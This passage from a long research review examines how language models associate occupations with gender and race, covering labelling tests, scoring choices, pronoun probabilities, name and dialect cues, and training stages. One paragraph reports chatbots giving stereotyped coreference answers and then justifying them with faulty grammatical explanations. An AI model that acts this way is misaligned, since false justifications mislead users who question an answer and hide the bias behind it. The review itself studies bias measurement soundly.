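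0.875 × log₂(0.875 ÷ 0.5) + 0.125 × log₂(0.125 ÷ 0.5) = 0.706 − 0.250 = 0.46 bits

With eight labels per occupation, only five results are possible:

| Split of the eight labels | KL divergence from an even split |
|---|---|
| 4 to 4 | 0 bits |
| 5 to 3 | 0.05 bits |
| 6 to 2 | 0.19 bits |
| 7 to 1 | 0.46 bits |
| 8 to 0 | 1 bit |

The steps get larger towards the bottom of the table. Changing the last differing label to match the others adds more than half a bit, so a model's average score depends mostly on how many occupations get the same label every time.

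Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.686 bits across the 41 occupations when the label was written last, the score it would get if every occupation had a 94-to-6 split. Eight labels per occupation can't produce that split, so the average must come from a mixture of unanimous and less one-sided occupations. Given the possible scores, anywhere from 18 to 28 of the 41 occupations were unanimous.

The model's overall totals do not show this. Across all occupations, 57% of its gender labels were Male and 43% were Female, a nearly even split. A model that labelled 23 occupations Male every time and the other 18 Female every time would have almost the same totals. The KL divergence of the totals is only 0.01 bits, so the score must be calculated for each occupation before averaging.

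### Comparison with the workforce

American occupations are also far from an even gender split, so some of Gemma-2-9B's score might reflect the labour market. One can check this by applying the same formula to labour-force shares from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The third column of this table shows how far each occupation is from an even split. The last column shows how far its workforce is from a model that always assigns each occupation its majority gender.

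| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Workforce compared with an even split | Unanimous majority label compared with the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 42.9% | 0.01 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Physician | 41.7% | 0.02 bits | 0.78 bits |
| Chief executive | 33.0% | 0.09 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Farmer | 25.7% | 0.18 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Elementary or middle school teacher | 79.2% | 0.26 bits | 0.34 bits |
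| Software developer | 20.3% | 0.27 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Librarian | 84.9% | 0.39 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Registered nurse | 87.3% | 0.45 bits | 0.20 bits |
| Carpenter | 3.1% | 0.80 bits | 0.05 bits |

Gemma-2-9B's labels are more one-sided than American employment. Across 21 of Shan and Mueller's 41 occupations, the workforce averages about 0.31 bits, less than half of the model's score. Even if each of the other 20 occupations employed only men or only women, the average for all 41 would be 0.65 bits, still below the model's score. Fifteen of the 21 workforce shares are for 2025. The other six, including those for secretaries and hairdressers, are 2021 figures from the Bureau that Chen and colleagues list.

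The scores depend as much on the choice of reference as on the labels. Shan and Mueller used the Bureau's data as the reference for education but an even split for gender. Against the Bureau's data, unanimous Male labels would have scored 0.05 bits for carpenters, which is almost perfect, and 0.81 bits for lawyers. Against an even split, both score 1 bit, the maximum. A model that labeled half of all carpenters as women would get a perfect score against an even split but would score 1.53 bits against the Bureau's data.

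An even split is a reasonable target for someone who wants a model to ignore occupation when it guesses gender. But a score measured against an even split doesn't distinguish between a model that exaggerates a small imbalance among lawyers and one that reflects a very large imbalance among carpenters. Comparing the model's guesses for each occupation with both an even split and the occupation's actual gender split would solve this.

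The education scores are also hard to compare with the others. Gemma-2-9B's education labels were 1.692 bits from the Bureau's figures, and its race labels were 0.910 bits from an even split, so education looks worse. Shan and Mueller also publish *normalised* scores, which divide each score by its theoretical maximum. On these, race looks worse, at 0.455 against 0.176 for education, because the maximum depends on the reference. The maximum is 2 bits for four equally common labels, but it can be much higher if the reference contains a rare category, such as janitors with doctorates.

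### How a slight lean becomes a unanimous label

The comparison with the workforce uses the labels that the model wrote, which may be much more one-sided than the probabilities behind them. For example, a model might give Male a probability of 0.58 for "physician", which is the actual share of men. Under greedy decoding it writes "Male" every time, unless the neighbouring words make another label more likely, and it scores 1 bit. A model with a probability of 0.99 gets the same score. Always choosing the more likely label is also the most accurate way to guess, so a model whose probabilities match the labour market exactly could get the worst possible bias score.

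The models also had no acceptable way to decline. The prompt offers two genders or four races, and Shan and Mueller discarded answers such as "None" and "Unknown" as invalid. That makes sense for a study of how a model forms its associations, but it excludes the answer that many people would consider best. Their score can show which option a model favors when it has to choose, but not how strongly it favors that option, or whether it would have mentioned gender if it hadn't been asked.

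### Writing the label first

The scores depend heavily on whether the label comes before or after the occupation, which suggests that they don't measure a stable property of the models. The table gives the normalised scores, where 0 means an even split and 1 means that every occupation gets a single label. The last row gives the average score that a model would get by labelling occupations at random, which is above 0 because eight random labels rarely divide evenly.

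| Model | Gender, label last | Gender, label first | Race, label last | Race, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.115 | – | 0.275 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.686 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.761 | 0.131 | 0.667 | 0.414 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.768 | 0.483 | 0.540 | 0.171 |
| Random labels | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

(Gemma-2-2B has no scores for the label-first version because it always wrote the label last, whatever the instructions.)

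Llama-3.1-8B's gender score fell from 0.761 to 0.131, close to the random level, but the model also became much worse at labelling names. Its accuracy fell from 88% to about 64% on gender, and from 88.5% to 33.3% on the race of Black names. The model apparently had trouble with the task itself, which produces mixed labels, so its low score doesn't show that it is nearly unbiased in this format. A low score can mean either that a model has no association or that it isn't following the instructions.

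Confusion explains the results for the two larger models less well. Llama-3.3-70B still labeled 83% to 89% of genders correctly when it wrote the label first, and at least 82.5% of each racial group's names. Yet its gender score fell by more than a third, and its race score dropped almost to the random level. Shan and Mueller suggest that writing the label first is a different kind of task, because the model then has to produce a name or occupation from a very large set of possible words. Another possible reason is that the occupation has less influence on a label written first, because the model has to look back at the list to find the next item, whereas a label written last comes straight after a word such as "nurse".

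The scores of 0.768 and 0.483 each measure the strength of Llama-3.3-70B's gender associations in only one format, so neither can be called the true strength. The label-last scores are probably better evidence that the associations exist, because the models label names more accurately in that format.

### Race labels

Race labels vary even more between models. These are the shares of all occupation labels that each model gave to each group, with the label written last:

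| Model | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.0% | 26.8% | 18.6% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.9% | 16.3% | 18.1% | 15.7% |

Gemma-2-9B's totals across races were close to even, but its labels for individual occupations averaged 0.910 bits from an even split, out of a maximum of 2. Random labels would average about 0.32 bits, so the model tended to associate particular occupations with particular races. Llama-3.1-8B labelled most occupations White and almost none Black.

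Llama-3.1-8B is more biased by Shan and Mueller's measure, but it is less clear which model represents the workforce more accurately. The prompt doesn't specify whether to name the most likely race for each occupation or the most over-represented one. A model that always named the most likely race would label nearly all of the 41 occupations White and score close to 2 bits, while one that named the most over-represented group would spread its labels much more widely, as Gemma-2-9B did. Llama-3.1-8B's 5.0% for Black is low under any interpretation, since Black people make up 12.7% of American workers. This comparison is rough because the test weights every occupation equally, even though there are far more cashiers than sheriffs.

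The format also affects the racial labels. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the label first, its share of White labels dropped from 49.9% to 26.0%, and each of the four groups received about a quarter of the labels. Llama-3.1-8B still labeled most occupations White, but its share of Hispanic labels fell from 20.6% to 4.6% and its share of Black labels rose from 5.0% to 13.4%. It would be a mistake to read the 5.0% as the model's estimate of how many workers are Black, since the figure changes with the word order.

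### Reading the probabilities directly

Researchers can avoid turning a slight lean into a unanimous answer by looking at the model's probabilities instead of the word it writes. Chen and colleagues did this in OccuGender, whose published version appeared in 2025. They chose 20 jobs done mostly by women and 20 done mostly by men. Women average 89.2% of workers in the first group, and men average 94.4% in the second.

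Half of their 50 prompt templates ask for the gender directly, for example by telling the model to picture a plumber and give the plumber's gender in one word. The other half lead up to a pronoun, as in "I recently met a plumber", which the model is likely to follow with "he", "she" or "they". For each prompt, the team added up the probabilities of the male words, the female words and the neutral or non-binary words, then divided each sum by the total of all three.

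They tested five open models, each before and after post-training. The next table shows four of the ten results, recalculated without the neutral answers to make them comparable with the Bureau's figures.

| | Women in female-dominated jobs: direct question | Women in female-dominated jobs: pronoun | Men in male-dominated jobs: direct question | Men in male-dominated jobs: pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
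| Llama-3-8B, before post-training | 55% | 58% | 85% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B, after post-training | 91% | 89% | 99% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-9B, before post-training | 87% | 66% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B, after post-training | 93% | 89% | 99.9% | 87% |
| US workforce, 2021 | 89% | 89% | 94% | 94% |

After post-training, both models' pronoun probabilities are very close to the workforce's gender shares for female-dominated jobs and somewhat less one-sided than those shares for male-dominated jobs. When asked directly, both models exaggerate the workforce's gender imbalance, especially for men. The post-trained Gemma-2-9B also averaged 0.686 bits in Shan and Mueller's test, so the same model can appear to exaggerate gender differences in employment or reflect them fairly accurately, depending on how researchers get the answer from it.

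The results of the two tests are compatible, partly because the tests use different jobs. OccuGender includes only jobs with a large majority of one gender, so models can't exaggerate that majority by much. It leaves out lawyers and physicians, the jobs for which a unanimous label is least accurate. Errors in opposite directions for individual jobs could also cancel out in its averages.

In the pronoun templates, post-training raised the probability of female words for female-dominated jobs in all five models. Before post-training, the models had given men a far larger share of these jobs than men actually hold. Chen and colleagues describe the change as an increase in bias, but it looks more like an improvement in accuracy because it brought the models closer to the Bureau's labour-market figures. Post-training also raised the share of neutral answers in some cases. For direct questions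 about female-dominated jobs, Gemma-2-9B's share rose from 0.1% to 13.2%.

Adding one sentence to the prompt can change the results more than post-training does. In a smaller experiment with ten templates, Chen and colleagues told the models to assume that women, men and non-binary people are equally represented in all professions, and to write about all genders with equal probability. When they asked the post-trained Llama-3-8B directly about male-dominated jobs, this instruction cut the probability of male words from 97.8% to 16.4%, and most of the remaining probability went to neutral words. In the pronoun templates, the shift went past parity. For jobs held almost entirely by men, "she" and other female words received 40.3% of the probability and male words only 9.3%. Other instructions with similar meanings had weaker effects.

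### Three ways to ask for a pronoun

Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024) compared formats most directly, in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They combined 20 sentences with 45 occupations, including some with a nearly equal gender balance, and tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and two older Google models. All the sentences were similar to "The cashier received compliments for her friendly demeanor." In one format, the model filled in a missing pronoun in the middle of the sentence. In another, it was given only the beginning and supplied the pronoun that came next. In the third, it chose the more likely of two complete sentences, one with "his" and one with "her". The team told the models to pick a gendered pronoun, so "their" wasn't an option.

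For each model and format, Döll and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the percentage of women in an occupation to the percentage of female pronouns. For an imaginary occupation that is half female, GPT-4's line gives 20% female pronouns for the missing word, 25% for the unfinished sentence and 77% for the pair of complete sentences. With the same sentences, GPT-4 therefore leans strongly towards men in the first two formats and strongly towards women in the third. The other three models switched in the same way. The researchers conclude that the format had more effect than the choice of model.

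In every format, occupations with more women still got more female pronouns. The ranking of occupations is therefore fairly robust, but the overall lean and the size of the differences depend on the format. The team acknowledges that the straight lines are only a rough summary, because a model that jumps from "he" to "she" at some threshold would produce an S-shaped curve.

### Pronouns with a right answer

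There is no correct label for "nurse", so the tests described so far measure occupational associations but don't show whether these are stereotypes. Two tests from 2018, WinoBias and Winogender, come closer to measuring stereotypes because their questions have correct answers. Each sentence mentions two people, and the model must identify which one a pronoun refers to. In WinoBias both people have occupations, like the physician and the secretary in the earlier example, while Winogender pairs a person with an occupation with someone like a customer or patient.

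The researchers write each sentence with different pronouns and compare the model's accuracy on each version. For example, one could test a model on "The mechanic told the customer that she needed another day to finish the repair". A model that takes "she" to be the customer but would take "he" to be the mechanic is applying an occupational stereotype.

Winogender has 720 sentences. In 240 of them the pronoun is neutral, and in another 240 it conflicts with the usual gender of the occupation. Shan and Mueller tested Gemma-2-9B before switching off any of its features, and it answered 78.5% of all the sentences correctly but only 69.6% of the conflicting ones. Their figures imply that it got about 87% right when a gendered pronoun fitted the stereotype. The gap of 17 percentage points comes purely from changing which gender goes with which occupation. It is less dramatic than the 0.686 bits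 but much better evidence of a harmful effect.

Hadas Kotek, Rikker Dockum and David Sun applied this approach to chatbots in 2023, using sentences modelled on WinoBias. According to Döll and colleagues' summary of the study, the models often relied on gender stereotypes and then justified their answers with faulty explanations. This matters because a user who doubts an answer is likely to ask for an explanation, and might get a false argument about grammar that hides the influence of gender.

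The sentences in these tests have been public for years, so newer models have probably seen them in training, and a good score may partly reflect memorization. Döll and colleagues wrote their own sentences for this reason.

### Word association and newer models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, developed the test that inspired Shan and Mueller's prompt. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with social groups. A language model gets a shuffled list of words, such as "management" and "wedding", and has to write one of two names, Ben or Julia, after each. The score is

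score = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

A score of 1 means every word follows the stereotype, 0 means no association, and −1 means every word goes against it. In one example, GPT-4 assigned 14 school subjects to "boy" or "girl". It gave "boy" five of the seven sciences and "girl" five of the seven humanities, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

The team tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found biased associations for 19 of them. GPT-4 had seemed almost free of bias on standard benchmarks, where it chose "not enough info" 98% of the time when a question lacked the information needed to answer it and offered that option. The models never refused the word-association task, but they refused about a fifth of a related set of decisions, which included who should lead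 a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. The decisions they did make were also biased, though less strongly than their word associations.

GPT-4 avoids judging a person when it lacks the information to do so, but still pairs men with science when it has to pair them with something. Post-training seems to have taught it to avoid the judgement without removing the association. However, the task itself may encourage the stereotyped answer. The words fall into two obvious groups and there are two names, so a model might reasonably infer that each group belongs to one name. It would then score either 1 or −1, even if only a very weak association determined which group went with Ben. As in Shan and Mueller's test, an extreme score needn't mean a strong association.

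Some newer data support this suspicion. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) applied the test to medical topics and found an average score of 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The average was 0.40 for gender and 0.61 for race. Scores that all lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.38 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.49. A good number of the individual answers must therefore have gone against the stereotype, and there were large swings in both directions that are not visible in the average.

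The bias has not decreased as models have improved. In the medical study, DeepSeek-Chat and ChatGPT-4o averaged 0.47 and 0.45, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.22. Bai and colleagues had also found that larger models tended to show more bias. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) gave seven models a version of the test that pairs words from Dutch street language or standard Dutch with names that suggest a migration background or none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were among the most biased, and their scores approached the maximum of 1 when the prompt explicitly named the groups. Larger models contain more information about who uses which words, and are probably also better at inferring which pairings the test is looking for, so these results don't show whether higher scores reflect stronger stereotypes or greater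 ability.

Most recent models can also reason in writing before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared word-association scores with and without such reasoning and found that it selectively reduces the bias. Neither this study nor the other two from 2026 provides a score for occupations that can be compared with Gemma-2-9B's 0.686. The models tested by Shan and Mueller and by Chen and colleagues all date from 2024 or earlier, so their figures are a poor guide to how today's leading models would label a nurse or a carpenter.

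## How strongly names, dialect and stated identity signal a group

The models in Shan and Mueller's labelling test got the race of most names right, which is good evidence that they have learned how Americans use names. But the test used mainly distinctive names, and the prompt contained little else. Chatbot users have all sorts of names, and they also reveal their gender or race by stating it or by how they write. A chatbot user's name is therefore a much weaker cue than the labelling scores suggest.

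### Names in official records

The names that researchers have used to represent Black applicants in discrimination experiments vary a lot in how strongly they signal race. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) examined such names using New York State birth records from 1994 to 2012. Among children given these names, 80% of those named Jamal and 84% of those named Latoya had Black mothers, but only 61% of those named Leroy and 56% of those named Keisha did.

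Most Black Americans don't have names like these. Only 18.9% of the Black children in the records had a name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. Black mothers used fifteen names more than 3,000 times each, including Ashley and Joshua. Of these, only Isaiah was more common among Black mothers than White ones. A distinctive name is strong evidence of a person's race, but most Black people can't be identified by first name alone.

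The United States has no national list of first names by race, so the figures also depend on whose names researchers count. Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, used mortgage applications to calculate racial shares for 4,250 names. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023), in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, did the same for about 136,000 first names using the voter files of six Southern states. In the mortgage data, 4.2% of people are Black, compared with about 22% in the voter files. By Bayes' rule, the racial share for a name depends partly on the group's share of the population counted. If a name is ten times as common among Black people as among everyone else, the probability that someone with this name is Black would be about 74% in the voter files but only 30% in the mortgage data.

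Rosenman and colleagues suspect that their own figures for Black people are slightly too high and that Tzioumis's are too low. One remedy, described in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, is to scale up the groups that rarely apply for mortgages until they match their share of the census. Even with better data, though, names don't identify race with certainty. When Rosenman and colleagues combined first, middle and last names with addresses, they still assigned 13.2% of voters to the wrong race and missed 41% of Asian Americans.

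Names are generally better evidence of gender, at least within one country. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* follows an earlier Swiss study by the same researchers, which found that commercial tools rarely assigned the wrong gender, although some left many names unassigned. But a name's usual gender can vary between cultures and change over time, and spelling a name in a different alphabet can remove the clue to gender, as *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* points out. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared the guesses of such tools with what 19,924 scholars said about themselves, and found that errors about both gender and race affected some people more than others.

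### How people interpret names

An experiment that uses names to signal race works only if people recognise the race each name is meant to signal. Gaddis found 89 experiments that had sent applications or enquiries under racially distinctive names, but fewer than a fifth had tested beforehand how people perceived the names. Gaddis therefore asked nearly 8,000 Americans what race they associated with various names. They were less likely to recognise a name as Black if, like Jalen or Nia, it was popular with highly educated Black mothers than if, like DaShawn or Tanisha, it was popular with less educated ones.

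In a later survey, *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed 600 full names to about 4,000 US residents to measure how often people recognise the intended group. Although the names came from lists of the most racially distinctive ones, respondents were not unanimous about any of them. The best-recognised Black name was Lakisha Jackson, at 89.1%, and the best-recognised White name was Thomas Wagner, at 93.1%. On average, respondents correctly identified 85% of names from their own racial group and 71% of names from other groups.

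By comparison, Llama-3.3-70B labelled at least 92.5% of each group's names correctly in Shan and Mueller's test. The comparison is loose because the names differed and the survey offered more racial categories, but it suggests that the larger models match American names to groups at least as well as most Americans do.

### What else a name suggests

Surveys confirm that a name like Lakisha suggests social class as well as race. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues collected about 152,000 judgements of names from 11,530 people. Respondents expected people with White and Asian names to have the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then people with Hispanic names. Respondents to the 2023 survey also thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be US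 citizens than people with White names.

Stating a person's education does not fully stop people from inferring social class from the name. In one of the surveys for their 2022 article, Crabtree and colleagues told respondents that the person had a high school, state university or Ivy League degree. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower social class than people with White names and the same degree. The gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates, so strong information about class can replace much of what people would otherwise infer from the name.

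Names suggest age and religion too. In the lists that one recent study used to represent Black and White Americans, the White names include Mordechai and Yitzchok, which suggest an Orthodox Jewish family, and the Black names include Fatima and Mohammad. One list of Black women's names contains Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which sound much older than Jalayah and Taniyah on another. If a model treated Mordechai and Mohammad differently, it could be responding to religion as much as race.

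It is less certain that these associations affect decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names on résumés. *Names, Expectations and the Black-White Test Score Gap* suggests that teachers do make a similar inference, and expect less of children whose names sound as though uneducated parents chose them. Surveys can't settle this, because people asked to guess a stranger's income may make a guess that would never have occurred to them while reading a CV.

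Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing names that signal the same race but different class backgrounds. In the New York records, about 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92% of those named Jabari. But only 12.8% of DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 56.8% of Jabaris'. If a model treats the two names alike but treats both differently from White names, class is unlikely to be the explanation.

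### Four ways to reveal a user's race

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether it matters how a model learns about a user's race or gender. They sent 14.8 million requests for advice to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the fully open OLMo2-7B. The users asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, whether somebody had treated them illegally, or what salary to request for a job, and the right answer never depended on their race or gender.

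The team added four kinds of cue to these requests:

- **A stated identity.** A short note before the question, in the style of a chatbot's stored memory, said for example that the user was a Black male.
- **A name.** The same kind of note gave the user's first name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three lists with little overlap.
- **A dialect.** GPT-5 nano translated the request into African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. "I have had" became "I done had", for instance. A native speaker checked every translated component and corrected two of the 546.
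- **A conversation history.** The request followed an earlier chat that a Black or White American had really had with a model.

To measure how clearly each cue conveyed race, the researchers gave the models the same requests and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or Unknown. The table gives the percentage of requests with a Black cue that each model classified as Black.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
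|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Name, from Southern voter files | 35.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Name, from mortgage applications | 11.9% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Name, from a survey of perceptions | 8.6% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Conversation history (two datasets) | 0.2% | 0.1% and 1.7% | 0% |

Names were a poor signal, and the results depended heavily on the list of names. The voter-file list contains names like Jamarcus and Quanisha, while the list based on perceptions includes Jackson, Naomi and Natasha. The models rarely mistook White users for Black ones. Llama-3.1-8B classified about 98% of the users with White names as White, but it also classified nearly everyone else as White, including users who had given no cue. OLMo2-7B also defaulted to White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown" when there was no cue.

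### Knowing a name's race and using it

Llama-3.1-8B labelled 88.5% of Black names correctly in Shan and Mueller's test, but here it identified at most 11.2% of users with Black names. The results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions.

Shan and Mueller asked about the names themselves and did not accept "Unknown" as an answer. Tonneau and colleagues asked about the person who wrote each request, and most requests were about something like weight loss or overtime pay. They told the model to consider "linguistic patterns, cultural references, health concerns, phrasing" and other background, but did not mention names. If the model was unsure, it had to choose the race that was more plausible given language patterns in the US population.

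That last instruction favours "White" for many names. If 12.7% of people are Black, as in the US workforce, a name must be about seven times as common among Black people as among others before "Black" is the more likely answer. Names such as Naomi may well not be that distinctive. But base rates can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B also missed nearly nine in ten users with names from the voter-file list, since most of those names are very distinctive.

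The model got 99.4% right when a note in the same position stated the user's race, so it wasn't overlooking the note that contained the name either. The most likely explanation is that it processed the name and had learned which race the name usually indicates, but didn't use it as evidence about the user unless the question drew attention to it. A labelling test therefore measures the associations a model has learned for names, but the model may use far less of that information when a name appears in passing.

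### Different cues, different conclusions about bias

A cue can affect a model's advice even if the model doesn't classify the user as Black. Tonneau and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the answers to each request with and without a cue. They then correlated the changes from two cues across all the requests. A correlation of 1 means that the changes rise and fall together perfectly.

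For Black users, names and stated identity had fairly similar effects, with a correlation of about 0.84. Dialect differed most from the other cues, with a correlation of about 0.49. The type of cue mattered more than the race it indicated. The effects of the same type of cue for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98, while the effects of different types of cue for users of the same race had a correlation of only about 0.66.

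Some of this probably has nothing to do with identity. Adding a note with any name changes the prompt, which may change the answer in the same way for Tyrone and Todd. A conversation history adds more than a hundred words on other topics. The researchers found that the prompt's reading difficulty helped predict the answer in all nine combinations of model and task.

They then checked for bias by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so that 1 means equal treatment. In eight of the nine combinations, the model appeared to favour Black users under at least one cue and White users under another, and the difference was too large to be chance. The same happened with gender, also in eight of the nine. On average, a single cue disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

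Names rarely gave a different result from the majority of cues, but this doesn't make them the most accurate cue. Three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names, so names strongly influenced the majority result.

The differences were mostly small. With GPT-5.2, the ratio for recommended salaries ranged only from 0.999 to 1.018, depending on the cue. The largest gap came from OLMo2-7B, which recommended salaries about 8% lower when the request was in African American English. This model never classified a user as Black because of dialect, so it apparently responded to the wording without making any recognisable guess about race. (The comparison for dialect is also less tidy than the others, because the "White" version was simply the original request in standard English.)

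The results make it risky to generalise from an experiment that changes only names. If the model's answers don't change, it may be unbiased, or it may not have associated the name with a group. Equal treatment of Tyrone and Todd is also weak evidence of how the model treats users who state their race or write in dialect.

### Sign-off names and gendered wording

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) found a similar contrast for gender. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that linguists have found are more common among women: hedges like "maybe", tag questions like "isn't it?", expressive adjectives like "lovely", and "we" instead of "I". The other avoided them.

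Across four models, the women-associated versions generally led to replies that were easier to read and used shorter words, although the results varied by model and type of document. GPT-4's replies to these versions were also less formal. The style of the prompt explained little of the variation in the replies, so the models were probably not just imitating the user.

The researchers then added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name. This table shows the average US school grade needed to read GPT-4's replies.

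| Document | Women-associated wording, woman's name | Women-associated wording, man's name | Men-associated wording, woman's name | Men-associated wording, man's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 9.56 | 9.60 | 9.93 | 9.92 |
| Job application | 13.35 | 13.21 | 13.72 | 13.73 |
| Resignation letter | 11.09 | 10.85 | 11.58 | 11.33 |

The gender of the name had no statistically significant effect on this or any other measure of complexity. The wording had a significant effect for emails and job applications, but the effect was less than half a school grade. Van Koevering and Field call the effects of wording large, which seems too strong for these figures.

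They also looked for the two cues inside a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover a fact from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. The best probe for wording told the two versions apart 98.8% of the time, while the best probe for the name's gender was right 71.7% of the time. Guessing would get 50% on either task.

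The probes used activations averaged over the whole prompt. The rewriting changed words throughout the prompt, whereas the name was a single word at the end, so averaging would have diluted its signal. The lower score shows that the name's signal was weaker across the prompt as a whole, not that the model failed to associate Mary with women. The weaker signal fits the name's lack of effect on the replies.

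The women-associated wording changed the replies, but the models may have been responding to its odd style rather than to gender. Human raters gave the women-associated versions an average of 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the men-associated versions and 4.37 for real prompts. In one example, a student's complaint about a homework grade became a request about "our class" and "our professor" with a tag question in each of the first two sentences, a style few women use.

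### Dialect and the occupations models assign

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence that a cue other than a name can trigger occupational associations, in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers who say the same thing in two dialects. The texts included 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard English. One pair described the relief of waking from a bad dream. The team placed each text in a prompt that asked about the person who said it without mentioning race, and measured the probability the model assigned to various occupations.

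In tests of 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the occupations that the models linked most strongly to standard English included professor, psychologist and economist. Those linked most strongly to African American English included cook, soldier and guard, along with singer, comedian and other entertainment jobs. Overall, the models were less likely to associate the 84 occupations with speakers of African American English than with speakers of standard English.

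The models generally linked less prestigious occupations more strongly to African American English. This relationship accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige, so there were many exceptions. Some of the pattern could reflect the labour market, since Black workers are under-represented in jobs such as law. But the dialect someone uses to describe a bad dream doesn't show whether they could be a professor. If an employer's software used such an association to assess an applicant, it would be applying an occupational stereotype.

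The models' associations were very different when the researchers mentioned race openly. GPT-4 associated African Americans most strongly with "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious", but speakers of the dialect with "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud". Training with human feedback seems to have contributed to this difference. GPT-3.5, which had such training, described African Americans more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3 did, but its associations with the dialect were no better. The researchers also tested for a general bias against dialects or against non-standard English, and concluded that neither could fully explain the results.

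Later studies found related effects with other dialects and newer models. Bui and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models discriminate against speakers of German dialects, and the 2026 study of Dutch street language found strong associations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Tonneau and colleagues' salary requests are only a partial check for African American English, because they state the job instead of asking the model to guess it. The dialect lowered the salaries that OLMo2-7B recommended, but it did not noticeably shift GPT-5.2's recommendations in the direction Hofmann and colleagues' results would predict.

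## The gender and race of workers in generated text, and where the pattern comes from

People who ask a chatbot for a story about a carpenter usually don't specify the carpenter's gender or race, so the model has to supply them, because characters tend to have names and pronouns. Such a request is closer to everyday use than a labelling test. Most recent studies in English find more women among the invented workers than among real ones. But the models still make nearly all carpenters men, so they still associate occupations with gender.

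### Matching, exaggerating and reversing

Researchers usually compare the share of women among a model's characters in an occupation with the share in the labour force. The model *matches* the labour force if the two shares are about the same. It *exaggerates* the imbalance if it makes the majority larger, for example by making 99% of nurses women when the real figure is 87%. It *softens* the imbalance if it keeps the same majority but makes it smaller, and *reverses* it if most of the characters are of the other gender.

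These terms describe one occupation at a time. Two numbers can describe a whole set of occupations:

log-odds of a woman in the text = shift + stretch × log-odds of a woman in the workforce

With a shift of 0 and a stretch of 1, the model matches the workforce in every occupation. A positive shift raises the share of women in every occupation. A stretch above 1 makes male-dominated jobs more male and female-dominated jobs more female. A model can do both, so one study can report too many women and another can report strong stereotypes, and both can be right.

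### One model at four stages of training

The most detailed evidence on how training affects these choices comes from OLMo 3 7B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) compared four of these copies in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. The first, the base model, has had only pretraining, and the second has also had supervised fine-tuning. The third was then trained on pairs of responses to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. The fourth has also had reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

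The four copies each wrote 2,400 stories about people in 15 occupations, or 9,600 in all. The prompt gave the person's job, stated whether they had been to university, and instructed the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. That instruction draws more attention to gender than most people's requests for a story would. Another language model classified the gender of each story's character. On a separate set of stories whose prompts stated the gender, its classifications matched the prompt 90.5% of the time.

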